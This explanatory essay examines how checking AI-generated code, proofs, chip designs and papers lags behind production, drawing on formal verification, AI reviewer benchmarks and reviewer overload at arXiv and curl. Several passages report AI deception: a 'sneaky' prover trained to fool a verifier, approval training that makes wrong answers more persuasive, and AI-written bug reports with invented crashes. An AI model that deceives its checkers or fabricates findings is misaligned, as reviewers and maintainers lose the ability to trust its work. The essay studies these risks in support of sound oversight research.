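When a change has no good tests, people have to judge it by reading the code. The port added about a million lines. At 400 lines an hour, reading them once would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Sumner compared many of them with the Zig originals, but he also relied on checking that the model instances reviewing the code were catching discrepancies.

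Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, argues that human review cannot work at all under these conditions, and gives the rule "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". He writes that studies show AI-assisted code contains more bugs that pass review because the code looks correct, but he doesn't name the studies.

A search for security flaws provides better figures on the shortage of reviewers. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview search 281 open-source projects, and Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives the results up to 22 May.

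| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by the model | 23,019 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 1,596 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 |
| Fixed in the projects' code | 97 |

Nearly 91% of the reviewed findings were real, but outside firms had looked at only 8% of the total. Anthropic attributed this to a shortage of people to check them. The number of fixes has probably risen since May, because some reports must have been recent then.

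The model's severity ratings were less reliable than its findings. Anthropic reports that people assessed 1,752 of the findings the model rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved one of those two ratings. Maintainers who used the model's ratings to decide what to fix first would spend some time on less serious problems.

A reviewer of AI-written code can't expect to work as quickly as the firms that confirmed these bugs. One bad input is enough to confirm a bug, but a reviewer has to judge that a change has no bugs before approving it.

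### Verification in chip design

Correcting an error in a chip's circuits often means manufacturing a new version, called a respin, whereas developers can fix a software bug with an update. Chip companies therefore verify their designs extensively before manufacturing them. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) surveyed 604 people working on chip projects and found that verification takes roughly half of project time and that most projects were behind schedule.

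Even a model that produced the design instantly would therefore save at most about half the time. It would save less if verification began during design, as it usually does, or if the model's design contained more errors.

In the survey, 5% of respondents working on custom chips also said the first manufactured version was good enough for production, compared with 14.4% in 2024. Harry Foster, chief verification scientist at Siemens, warns in *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) against blaming any single cause. Chips now contain more processors, depend more on software, and must meet more safety and security requirements. The survey also had many respondents from processor and AI accelerator projects, which are among the most complicated. Siemens sells verification tools, so it has an interest in presenting verification as a growing problem.

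In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of respondents report using AI beyond trials, mostly to find the causes of failures, write tests and analyse which parts of a design the tests cover. Only 9.0% have integrated it broadly into their verification work. One of the main obstacles is that engineers can't tell whether to trust its results. The survey does not show how these projects would have gone without AI, so their low success rate is not evidence that AI fails to help.

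Testing each part faster would still leave some failures undiscovered. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) notes that every block of a chip can be correct, and every formal check can pass, while the finished product fails. Suppose a memory controller's specification allows it up to 10 microseconds to wake, and the software's specification allows the software to use it after waiting 5. Both parts pass their own tests, but together they fail whenever the controller takes longer than 5 microseconds. An engineer who checks only one part won't discover that the two specifications conflict.

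### A correct calculation for the wrong floor

A structural calculation can fail in the same way, even when it is short enough to check by hand. Suppose an engineer is choosing steel beams for a floor. The beams are 6 metres long, rest on supports at both ends, and stand 3 metres apart. The floor weighs 3.5 kilonewtons per square metre, and the engineer allows another 2.5 for people and furniture, a typical value for an office. Each metre of beam carries a 3-metre-wide strip of floor, so the load is

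w = (3.5 + 2.5) × 3 = 18 kN per metre

The largest bending moment, which measures how strongly the load bends the beam, occurs in the middle of the span:

M = wL²/8 = 18 × 6²/8 = 81 kNm

If the beam can withstand 130 kNm, it has a safety margin of 1.6. The formula and arithmetic are right. But the owner plans to use the room as an archive, and shelves full of paper can weigh 7.5 kN per square metre. That raises the load to 33 kN per metre and the bending moment to 148.5 kNm, so the beam fails.

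Repeating the calculation with the same inputs will give 81 kNm again, however many engineers or language models do it. A proof assistant could correctly certify that the beam carries the stated load. To find the mistake, someone has to ask what the room is for. An independent check of a structure is therefore worth much more, but also takes longer, if the second engineer works out the loads from the site and the owner's plans instead of taking them from the first engineer's report.

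### Licensing a nuclear reactor

For a nuclear plant, the law requires a regulator to repeat much of this questioning. In October 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) completed its safety review of an application to build four gas-cooled reactors at a chemical site in Texas. According to the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026), the agency's staff examined the whole application, and an advisory committee independently examined the parts of the safety case that were new or unusual.

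The application departed from the agency's usual guidance in some places, so the staff had to decide whether each departure was acceptable. They concluded that there was "reasonable assurance" that the final design would have an adequate safety margin. They also judged whether the company had the money and expertise to build the plant. No calculation about the design can settle that question, because it concerns who will be responsible for the reactors. The evaluation covers only a preliminary design, so the final one will need further review.

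AI has cut months off the agency's licensing reviews, according to Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). She added that the agency was still testing how far automated tools could improve its work. Those months matter because a delayed plant costs money and produces no power. But the Texas application needed judgements about acceptable departures, safety margins and a company's competence. The staff made those judgements and recommended that the agency's commissioners adopt them. If software found the relevant documents faster, the same people would still be responsible for the decision.

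### From one kernel to 123 libraries

Formal verification of software is the best evidence that engineering checks can become much faster. Engineers prove that a program behaves as specified on every possible input, instead of testing it on selected ones, and a proof assistant checks the proof. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 435 lines of code per person-year. At the same rate, verifying the old version of Bun would have taken more than 1,200 person-years.

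Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that language models would change this. They are unusually well suited to writing such proofs, because the proof assistant rejects their mistakes and they can try again.

Ten months later, Anthropic and the start-up Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously tests widely used software. Each fuzz test feeds varied inputs to one part of a library, called an entry point, and reports any crash. The researchers turned the expected result of each test into a theorem stating that for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points, and the proof assistant Rocq checked them.

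A proof like this covers far more inputs than fuzzing can. There are about 10²⁴ possible ten-byte files, so 100 billion fuzzing runs could try fewer than one in ten trillion of them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found bugs unnoticed for years and patched some libraries before proving anything about them.

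Smith (2026) puts the length of the proofs at 180 million lines in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, while Keles (2026) writes of a billion lines in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Either would be far too much for a person to read, but Rocq has checked the proofs.

### What the software proofs leave open

The comparison with seL4 overstates the progress, because seL4's developers proved much more about each line of code. They proved that the kernel does what its specification requires. Anthropic's theorem establishes only that the programs don't crash or misuse memory, so it would still hold if an image library returned a black square for every photograph.

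EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists further limits. The guarantee covers only the chosen entry points, so other parts of a library may still contain bugs. It assumes a fixed amount of memory and a program that does one thing at a time, so it does not cover errors that arise when two threads change the same data at once. The proofs apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors, and depend on a model of how RISC-V and the Linux operating system behave. If that model is wrong, a proven program could still crash on a real machine.

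Some of these limits are already easing. Most servers and many personal computers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model than those of RISC-V. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program for x86. The work covers one program so far, but the two companies behind it are building tools they intend to reuse.

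Proofs can also establish much more than the absence of crashes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind verified central parts of the software behind Signal, the encrypted messaging service. Among other properties, they proved forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean. The result depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor works. An agent helped write the specifications under human guidance. At 100 lines an hour, reading the trusted lines would take 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks. That is a tiny fraction of the time it would take to read the proof, but the work is still slow and requires an expert.

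Specialists see the same shift. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how the head of Claude Code had a model formalise one of Anthropic's software kits and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept the bugs were real, and say formalising code is an excellent way to find bugs because it forces people and models to state their assumptions. But they argue that such a run does not show the code is correct, and that the difficult part is now choosing the right specification and model. Their company sells this service, but the contradictory chip specifications and the archive floor illustrate the same difficulty.

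One specification can sometimes serve many tasks. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes translating formal code from Rocq to Lean. People defined once what a faithful translation is, and software generated the specification for each new piece from that definition. Theorem says this made verification 350 times as fast as by hand. The method suits translations because, as with Bun, the original already determines what the new version should do. A new product has no original, so its designers have to work out the requirements themselves.

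Proofs about physical structures usually have to start from less exact descriptions than proofs about software. A software proof can rely on a nearly exact description of the processor, because its designers publish what each instruction is supposed to do. A formal proof that a bridge's foundations will hold would be only as reliable as the engineers' estimates of the ground's strength, which come from a limited number of boreholes.

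## How far AI reviewers can take over the checking

Most research never reaches a form that a proof assistant can check, so somebody has to read it. Having a language model read a paper costs about as little as having it write one. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) argues that models therefore have to do part of the reviewing, because human readers can't keep up. Experts would then read only what the models pass, or investigate only what the models object to.

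### What a useful reviewer needs

An AI reviewer has to catch a large share of errors, especially if nobody else will read the work closely. It also has to raise few false alarms, because a person has to investigate each one. Finally, its mistakes should be independent of the author's. If the model that wrote a proof and the model that reviews it both treat the same false lemma as true, the review will not catch the error.

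False alarms can use up all the time that an AI reviewer saves. Suppose ten of 100 papers each contain a fatal error, and an expert always finds it by reading the paper for 12 hours. Reading all the papers takes 1,200 hours, or 120 hours per error. An AI reviewer finds eight of the ten errors, and the expert needs an hour to check each objection it raises, whether the objection is right or wrong.

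| False alarms per paper | Expert's total hours | Hours per error found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58 | 7 |
| 2 | 208 | 26 |
| 12 | 1,208 | 151 |

The AI reviewer saves the expert a lot of time if it raises two false alarms per paper, though two errors go unnoticed. If it raises 12 per paper, the expert would do better to ignore it and read the papers.

### Finding errors in published papers

Early AI reviewers were closer to the bottom row. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 83 papers with 91 errors that the original authors had acknowledged in a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of its objections, about 1 in 16, matched a known error. The study counted the rest as false alarms, although a few may have been real errors that nobody had reported.

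*The Verification Bottleneck*, a conference paper about trust in AI-assisted science, still gives 21% as the share of errors that current AI detects, but newer systems do much better. Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) divides a paper into segments, uses more computing on the difficult ones, and searches the web to remove objections based on papers or theorems that don't exist. Jayaram and colleagues tested it on 26 of the papers behind the 21% figure, which contained 29 errors in equations or proofs. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the errors, and PAT, using the same model, found 89.7%.

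The rise from 21% to 90% exaggerates the progress, because the two tests were different. Google's test left out duplicated images, none of which o3 had found. o3 had already found 62.6% of errors in equations and proofs when given four attempts. Google also used more lenient grading, and Gemini 3.1 Pro may have seen some of the corrections during training. The comparison between PAT and a single call is fairer, but it covers only detection rates, not how many false alarms an expert would have had to investigate.

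Authors who used PAT reported both real errors and false alarms. An earlier version, which Google offered to people submitting papers to two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. Of the authors who answered a survey, 11.6% at STOC and 35.4% at ICML said it had found a significant gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. One author described "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months". But only 55.8% at STOC and 64.8% at ICML thought the feedback was mostly or entirely factual. An author can often dismiss a mistaken objection within minutes, whereas an outside referee may have to work through the proof first.

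False alarms seem to be less common with recent models, at least for some users. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Alonso Castillo-Ramirez (2026) reports that AI checked a few dozen published papers in familiar research areas and flagged errors in five, all of which had real errors. One of the five was a paper that Castillo-Ramirez had co-written in 2023 and had long had doubts about. This is weak evidence about the detection rate, since nobody knows how many errors the other papers contain.

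Even when an AI reviewer's objections are correct, someone has to spend time deciding which ones affect the paper's conclusions. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that a checker based on GPT-5 found an average of 4.7 objective mistakes per published AI paper.

### How often AI graders pass a flawed proof

An AI reviewer can give a verdict on the whole proof instead of listing errors. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared such verdicts with those of human experts. Five language models wrote proofs for 272 advanced undergraduate and early graduate problems. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs, and seven AI judges also graded them. The table shows three of the AI judges.

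| Grader | All proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | – |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was the closest to the experts', but only because its mistakes partly cancelled out. It passed 39.6% of the flawed proofs and rejected 12.3% of the correct ones. A developer who compared only the pass rates would have thought it was a good judge.

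GPT-5.2 Pro passed the smallest share of flawed proofs. Even so, these figures imply that about one in six of the proofs it passed was flawed, down from about one in three before the check. That improvement is useful for choosing which proofs to read first, but not enough for relying on a proof without reading it.

Stricter instructions did not bring GPT-5.2 Pro's scores closer to the experts'. When Gonzalez and colleagues gave it a second marking scheme that penalised using advanced theorems without proof, the correlation between its scores and the experts' went from 0.69 to 0.67. Two of the weaker judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max, also tended to give higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, which doesn't affect correctness. All seven judges are now at least about a year old, and current models probably catch more errors, but the problems were easier than research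 mathematics.

### Giving the reviewer a smaller task

A model that reads a long proof all at once can lose track of what the author has established. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) first have a model rewrite the proof as short modules in ordinary language. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument that connects them. The model then checks the modules one at a time, assuming that the earlier results each one uses are correct. Finally, it decides which objections from these checks matter.

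In one solution to an olympiad problem, a proposition showed that a certain set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma treated this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. But the set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition and not the second. The model caught the error in the rewritten proof, where the proposition stood next to the argument that misused it.

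Unlike a Lean proof, a pseudo-formal proof comes with no guarantee of correctness. The model can misjudge a module or change the argument while rewriting it. But the method works in areas of mathematics that Lean's libraries don't cover yet.

Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on solutions from First Proof's second batch, for which they had the human referees' reports. They left out one system whose proofs had too many errors, and every solution on which the referees disagreed. Of the 16 solutions left, three were correct and the other 13 contained 24 errors. With GPT-5.5, the method found 66% of the errors, and 77% of its objections matched a referee's. When GPT-5.5 reviewed the original proofs instead, it found 54% of the errors, and about the same share of its objections matched.

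In the clearest cases, the better method still missed about eight of the 24 errors. One fatal error is enough to reject a proof, so the method may have caught a larger share of the flawed proofs than of the individual errors. But the test included only three correct proofs, which is too few to measure how often the method would reject good work. The researchers also tried the method with a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, on 100 papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake. It missed about 40% of the known errors even after eight runs.

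Rejecting good work matters most when correct solutions are rare. If a reviewer passes a wrong proof, an expert wastes some hours, but if it rejects the only correct proof of an open problem, the discovery may be lost. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, therefore fix the share of correct solutions that a reviewer may reject, for example at 5%, and then try to reject as many wrong ones as possible. If p is the share of solutions that are correct, s the share of correct solutions that pass, and d the detection rate, the number of solutions an expert reads for each correct one is on average

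1 + (1 − p)(1 − d) / (ps)

Their system, OSVerify, looks for errors and assesses them in separate steps. In the first, a model searches the whole solution, then each half and each quarter, and lists everything that might be wrong. In the second, a model checks, one at a time, whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution.

Judging a specific suspected error is much easier than judging a whole solution. Nie and colleagues measured how well an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, could tell right from wrong on First Proof solutions, using a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on specific suspected errors. The table shows the detection rates on those solutions when the reviewer may reject at most 5% of the correct ones. The last column applies the formula to a batch in which 10% of the solutions are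 correct.

| Reviewer | Detection rate | Solutions read per correct one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10.0 |
| Same model, 16 votes on each solution | 35.9% | 7.1 |
| OSVerify | 58.0% | 5.0 |
| OSVerify with extra training | 62.3% | 4.6 |

OSVerify halves the expert's reading, but four of every five solutions the expert reads are still wrong. The researchers used weak models to imitate problems too hard for the reviewer to solve, so a stronger model might do better. But they set the threshold for rejection using the same solutions they tested on. A user with new problems would have to guess the threshold and would probably get worse results.

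With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in each of 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI, and human experts confirmed them. OpenAI's own models had overlooked these mistakes. The main results survived revision.

### When author and reviewer make the same mistakes

Running an AI review again is cheap, but Barkallah and colleagues found that extra runs of GPT-5.5 hardly increased the share of First Proof errors it found, because it kept missing the same ones. One ordinary review found 54% of the errors. If each run had missed errors independently of the others, three runs would have found 1 − 0.46³, or about 90%.

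A different model will miss many of the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice among them would have produced agreement a third of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies, so the problem may grow as models improve.

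Kim and colleagues also had some of the models mark the others' answers. The judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked wrong answers as correct whenever they would have given the same ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews above AI-written ones, but an AI judge strongly preferred the AI-written ones. It gave the human drafts 310 points for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490, on a scale like the one used to rank chess players.

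Choosing an AI reviewer from another company may help less than people expect. Gonzalez and colleagues found that AI judges barely favoured proofs by models from their own family, and that they passed flawed proofs from other families as well.

Adding a second model can still help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, was no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work.

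Changing how the reviewer searches can also help. A recent paper proved the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for more than 50 years. Nie and colleagues report that OSVerify found a mistake in an earlier version that human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. Those 12 rounds used only two models, both among the strongest available, so their favourable reviews were much weaker evidence than 12 independent reviews would have been.

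In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) describes using AI for research. Idrissi gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them to find what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically. The objections often save time, but Idrissi does not count agreement among the models as confirmation, because their errors are not independent.

### Counterexamples in 793 papers

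Shared mistakes also make it hard to interpret a recent survey of the mathematical literature. For *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from 793 papers on the preprint server arXiv and search for counterexamples. They then verified each counterexample and classified it by severity.

| Most serious finding | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
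|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Gap in the wording, but the intention is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.95% | 1.46% |

The percentages for major errors correspond to 39 of the earlier papers and two of the later ones. If the true rate had stayed at 5.95%, a sample of 137 papers would include two or fewer papers with major errors only about 1% of the time. The fall is therefore probably real, but with only two cases, the later rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.2% and 5%.

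Gehrunger thinks the likely explanation is that some authors now run an AI check before they post a paper, and fix what it finds. Many colleagues have told Gehrunger that they do this. But Gehrunger adds that a model may have more trouble finding errors in arguments that a model wrote. More than a quarter of the papers posted in August and September acknowledged using AI.

Both explanations would produce the same fall in the share of papers flagged. Suppose 10% of papers contain a major error and the model finds 60% of these errors, so it flags 6% of papers. If three quarters of authors run the same check first and correct what it finds, the model will flag only 1.5% of papers, and the share with a major error will fall to 5.5%. If instead nobody corrects anything, but errors in AI-written papers are so hard to see that the model finds only 15% of them, it will also flag 1.5% of papers, but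 10% will still contain a major error.

To tell these cases apart, experts would have to check a random sample of the papers in which the model found no errors. That would be slow, but much faster than checking all of them. In the first case, the errors left in the papers are the ones the model can't find, so a journal that ran the same model on a submission would learn little about whether the paper was correct.

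The survey also covers only errors that a counterexample can expose. A true theorem has no counterexample, even if its proof is wrong. The gap in Fukui's magic square proof, for example, did not make the theorem false. The survey therefore can't show how many of the 793 papers contain valid proofs.

### Training models to write work that is easier to check

Developers can also train the model that writes the output to make it easier to check. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI tested a prover–verifier game on school-level mathematics problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct, and rewarded a larger model, the prover, for writing correct solutions that the verifier accepted. They also trained a "sneaky" prover to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepted, and used those solutions to make the verifier harder to fool in the next round.

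As training went on, people with limited time got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. Training a model only to reach correct answers could make its solutions harder to follow. The experiment suggests that a model can learn to write for a weaker reader, and that a similar method can teach it to deceive that reader. Which one it learns depends on whether the reward requires correct solutions.

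Developers can require this in school mathematics because they have the answers, which they usually lack for research. Barkallah and colleagues suggest training models to write proofs in the pseudo-formal style from the start, which would remove the risk of changing the argument in translation. Every module would have to state its premises, so readers would notice if an author called a hard step standard instead of giving the argument. Nobody has yet shown that this would help human referees, but it would address one of First Proof's main complaints about AI proofs.

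### Whether evaluation is easier than generation

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, have argued for years about how far checking can keep up with production. Some want AI to do much of the alignment research. This is safe only if people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, can tell good research from research that only looks good.

In 2022, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, listed "Evaluation is easier than generation" as one of five reasons for optimism in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He said the principle holds across many fields, including alignment research. His talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* explains how AI could help with evaluation. A person may not be able to find a bug in a long program, but can often judge whether a bug that a model points out is real.

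The OSVerify experiment supports that part of the argument, since gpt-oss-120b was much better at judging a suspected error than a whole solution. But a person or model still has to suspect the right error, and a model that produces good work can't necessarily do this. Barkallah and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which Gemini Deep Think, which had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, graded olympiad proofs with only 50% accuracy.

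John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, rejects the general principle that checking is easier than generating. He argues that people who find it obvious are usually thinking of problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check by definition. For other problems, checking is harder. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop. Software security is a more practical example. A competent programmer can write a small, simple program without security holes, but may be unable to rule them out in a large program written by someone else.

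One reply is that a checker doesn't have to accept every kind of program. If it isn't clear whether a program stops, the checker can reject it and require one that clearly does. Lean, for example, rejects any proof that doesn't spell out its steps, even if the proof is valid. This reply is convincing where people can say what form a checkable answer should take. It helps less with properties they care about but can't test for, because a model could pass every test and still lack them.

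Another objection is that choosing the ideas that most impress human reviewers also favours ideas that fool them. This was raised in a comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a proposal to build AI that does alignment research, and one reply was that it is unclear how serious the problem is for such research. Wen and colleagues later observed the problem on a small scale, when training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing. How serious it is in a given field depends on how often results show reviewers that they were wrong.

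The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a position between Leike's and Wentworth's. In a 2025 talk, published as *video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he argues that some parts of alignment research are much easier to evaluate than others. Researchers can evaluate formal work by checking proofs, and empirical work by running experiments. For example, they can train a model to deceive its users in a known way, then test whether a new method detects the deception.

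Conceptual research is harder to evaluate. It includes questions such as whether a safety argument covers everything that could go wrong, or how a system more capable than any existing one would behave if it had a real opportunity to seize power. Researchers can't safely run the decisive experiment, they have no formal statement to prove, and experts disagree about what a good answer looks like. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems can first do much of the research that people can evaluate, and that the results will make it safer to trust AI with the rest.

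The tests of AI reviewers show how difficult that second step could be. Each test measured a detection rate by comparing the reviewer's objections with errors that people had planted, acknowledged or confirmed. Conceptual safety research has no agreed list of errors, so nobody could use this method to measure how many an AI reviewer had missed.

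## What happens when many cheap submissions share a few reviewers

People who use a language model for their own work also have to check its output, so they have a reason to stop when checking takes too much effort. Someone who sends a model's proof to a journal can leave the checking to the journal, which has to find referees who usually work for nothing and have other manuscripts waiting. Each new submission makes the others wait longer or leaves referees less time to read them.

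### How effort used to filter submissions

Suppose a paper takes g hours to write, has probability q of being accepted, and would be worth B hours of work to its author if accepted. Writing it is worthwhile for the author if

qB > g

Suppose acceptance is worth 200 hours of work to an author. A weak paper with a 20% chance of acceptance is then worth 40 hours on average, so the author is better off not writing it if it takes 100 hours. A strong paper with a 90% chance is worth 180 hours, so the author writes it. If a model cuts the writing time to 5 hours, both papers are worth submitting. This calculation leaves out the reviewers' time, which the author has no reason to consider.

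Nobody designed this filter, but according to Ma, peer review, citations and journals' reputations all depended on it. The preprint server arXiv did too. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that practical limits used to restrict how fast people could write papers, so arXiv's volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few who far exceeded them.

Good researchers also submit more when writing gets faster. Kearns and Roth (2026), in *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*, describe how AI agents helped them write a 50-page paper in three weeks instead of months. They estimate that the agents' proofs were right about three quarters of the time. That accuracy is very useful to an expert who can find the errors, but a careless author may submit the incorrect proofs too.

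If software removed every error, reviewers would still have to decide which of the correct papers matter. Kearns and Roth think the main purpose of peer review is to direct researchers' attention to the most promising work, and a proof assistant can't determine which work that is.

### When the work exceeds the reviewers' hours

If N papers arrive each month, each takes c hours to check, and the reviewers have H hours between them, they can keep up only if

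N × c ≤ H

If reviewers have 1,000 hours a month and spend 10 hours on each paper, they can review 100 papers a month. If 200 arrive each month and the reviewers check as carefully as before, the backlog grows by 100 a month. After a year, 1,200 papers are waiting, and a new one has to wait a year for its turn.

The reviewers could instead spend 5 hours on each paper. Suppose this lowers the share of incorrect papers they catch from 80% to 60%, and they pass every correct paper. Of the original 100 papers, 50 are correct, but only 20 of the additional 100 are.

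| | 100 papers, 10 hours each | 200 papers, 5 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Correct papers accepted | 50 | 70 |
| Wrong papers accepted | 10 | 52 |
| Share of accepted papers that are correct | 83% | 57% |

Submissions have doubled, but false acceptances have risen fivefold. Quicker checks also encourage weak submissions. If a wrong paper's chance of acceptance rises from 20% to 40%, its author can justify spending up to 80 hours on it instead of 40, so more wrong papers may arrive and leave reviewers even less time for each submission.

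### arXiv's limits on submissions

arXiv's moderators decide whether a paper meets basic standards and is of scholarly interest, which takes far less time than refereeing it. Even so, they can't keep up. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016. The monthly figure took eight years to double, reaching 20,569 in September 2024, and then almost doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. Spending just five minutes on each of those would take about 3,400 hours, a month's work for 21 full-time staff.

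Some of the growth is real research that AI has made faster. But arXiv also reports more "thin papers of narrow scope", more studies split into several papers, and more dense papers written by AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers, and that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result (Gault, 2026).

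arXiv has tightened its rules several times. In October 2025 it announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would take survey articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had reviewed and accepted them. A survey needs no new results, so a model can write one quickly. The rule saves the moderators' time by relying on reviewers elsewhere, who are short of time too. In January 2026 arXiv began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit AI slop. Since 1 October, nobody may submit more than two papers a month or have more than three under consideration at once.

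In October, the first month of the cap, arXiv received 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This was another record, 4% above September's. The number might have risen further without the cap, but the cap does not limit how many people submit. About 21,000 people could produce that total by sending two papers each, without breaking the rule. The cap also applies to the person who submits a paper, not to co-authors, so members of a large group can take turns, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out.

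### AI-written reviews and fabricated references

Reviewers who are short of time can use a model too. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference. If each paper gets three reviews and the AI-generated reviews are spread at random, about half of all papers get at least one AI-generated review (1 − 0.79³ ≈ 51%).

An AI review may find real errors, but an editor who asked for an expert's judgement may not know that a model wrote the review. A detailed review used to be good evidence that somebody had read the paper closely, because it was hard to write one otherwise. It is now weaker evidence of that, just as good writing is now weaker evidence that a paper is correct.

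The 21% figure is approximate because software that detects AI-written text makes mistakes. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) mentions a study in which detectors misclassified more than half of the samples by non-native English writers as AI-generated.

Fabricated references are easier to count, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. Rock-Torcivia describes an analysis of 2.5 million biomedical papers, which found 2,564 with one or two fabricated references and 246 with three or more. Together, these make up about one paper in 890. According to ChatAI, the study found that the share rose from one paper in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026.

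One in 277 is under 0.4%, although a co-author of the study called its findings "conservative underestimates". A paper with an invented reference can still have a correct main result. But looking up a reference takes about a minute and requires little expertise. Checking 40 references would take about 40 minutes, about a third of the time the *BMJ* reviewers spent on a manuscript. If authors and reviewers let invented references through, they may well have skipped harder checks too.

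Published errors also tend to go uncorrected. Publishers had corrected or retracted only 1.6% of the flagged papers, none of them because of the references. The flagged papers included 28 clinical trial studies and 79 systematic reviews, which can influence how doctors treat patients.

### The reports sent to curl

Software maintainers have a similar queue. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations. Anyone can report a suspected security hole, and a team has to find out whether it is real. In September 2025 the team had seven members and received three or four reports a week. curl's founder, Stenberg (2025), writes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that assessing one took from a few hours to several days.

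curl had paid for valid reports since 2019, and the programme had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. More than 15% of reports used to be right, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Some AI-written reports described functions that did not exist and crashes that had never happened. Stenberg ended the payments in January 2026 to remove the incentive to make things up.

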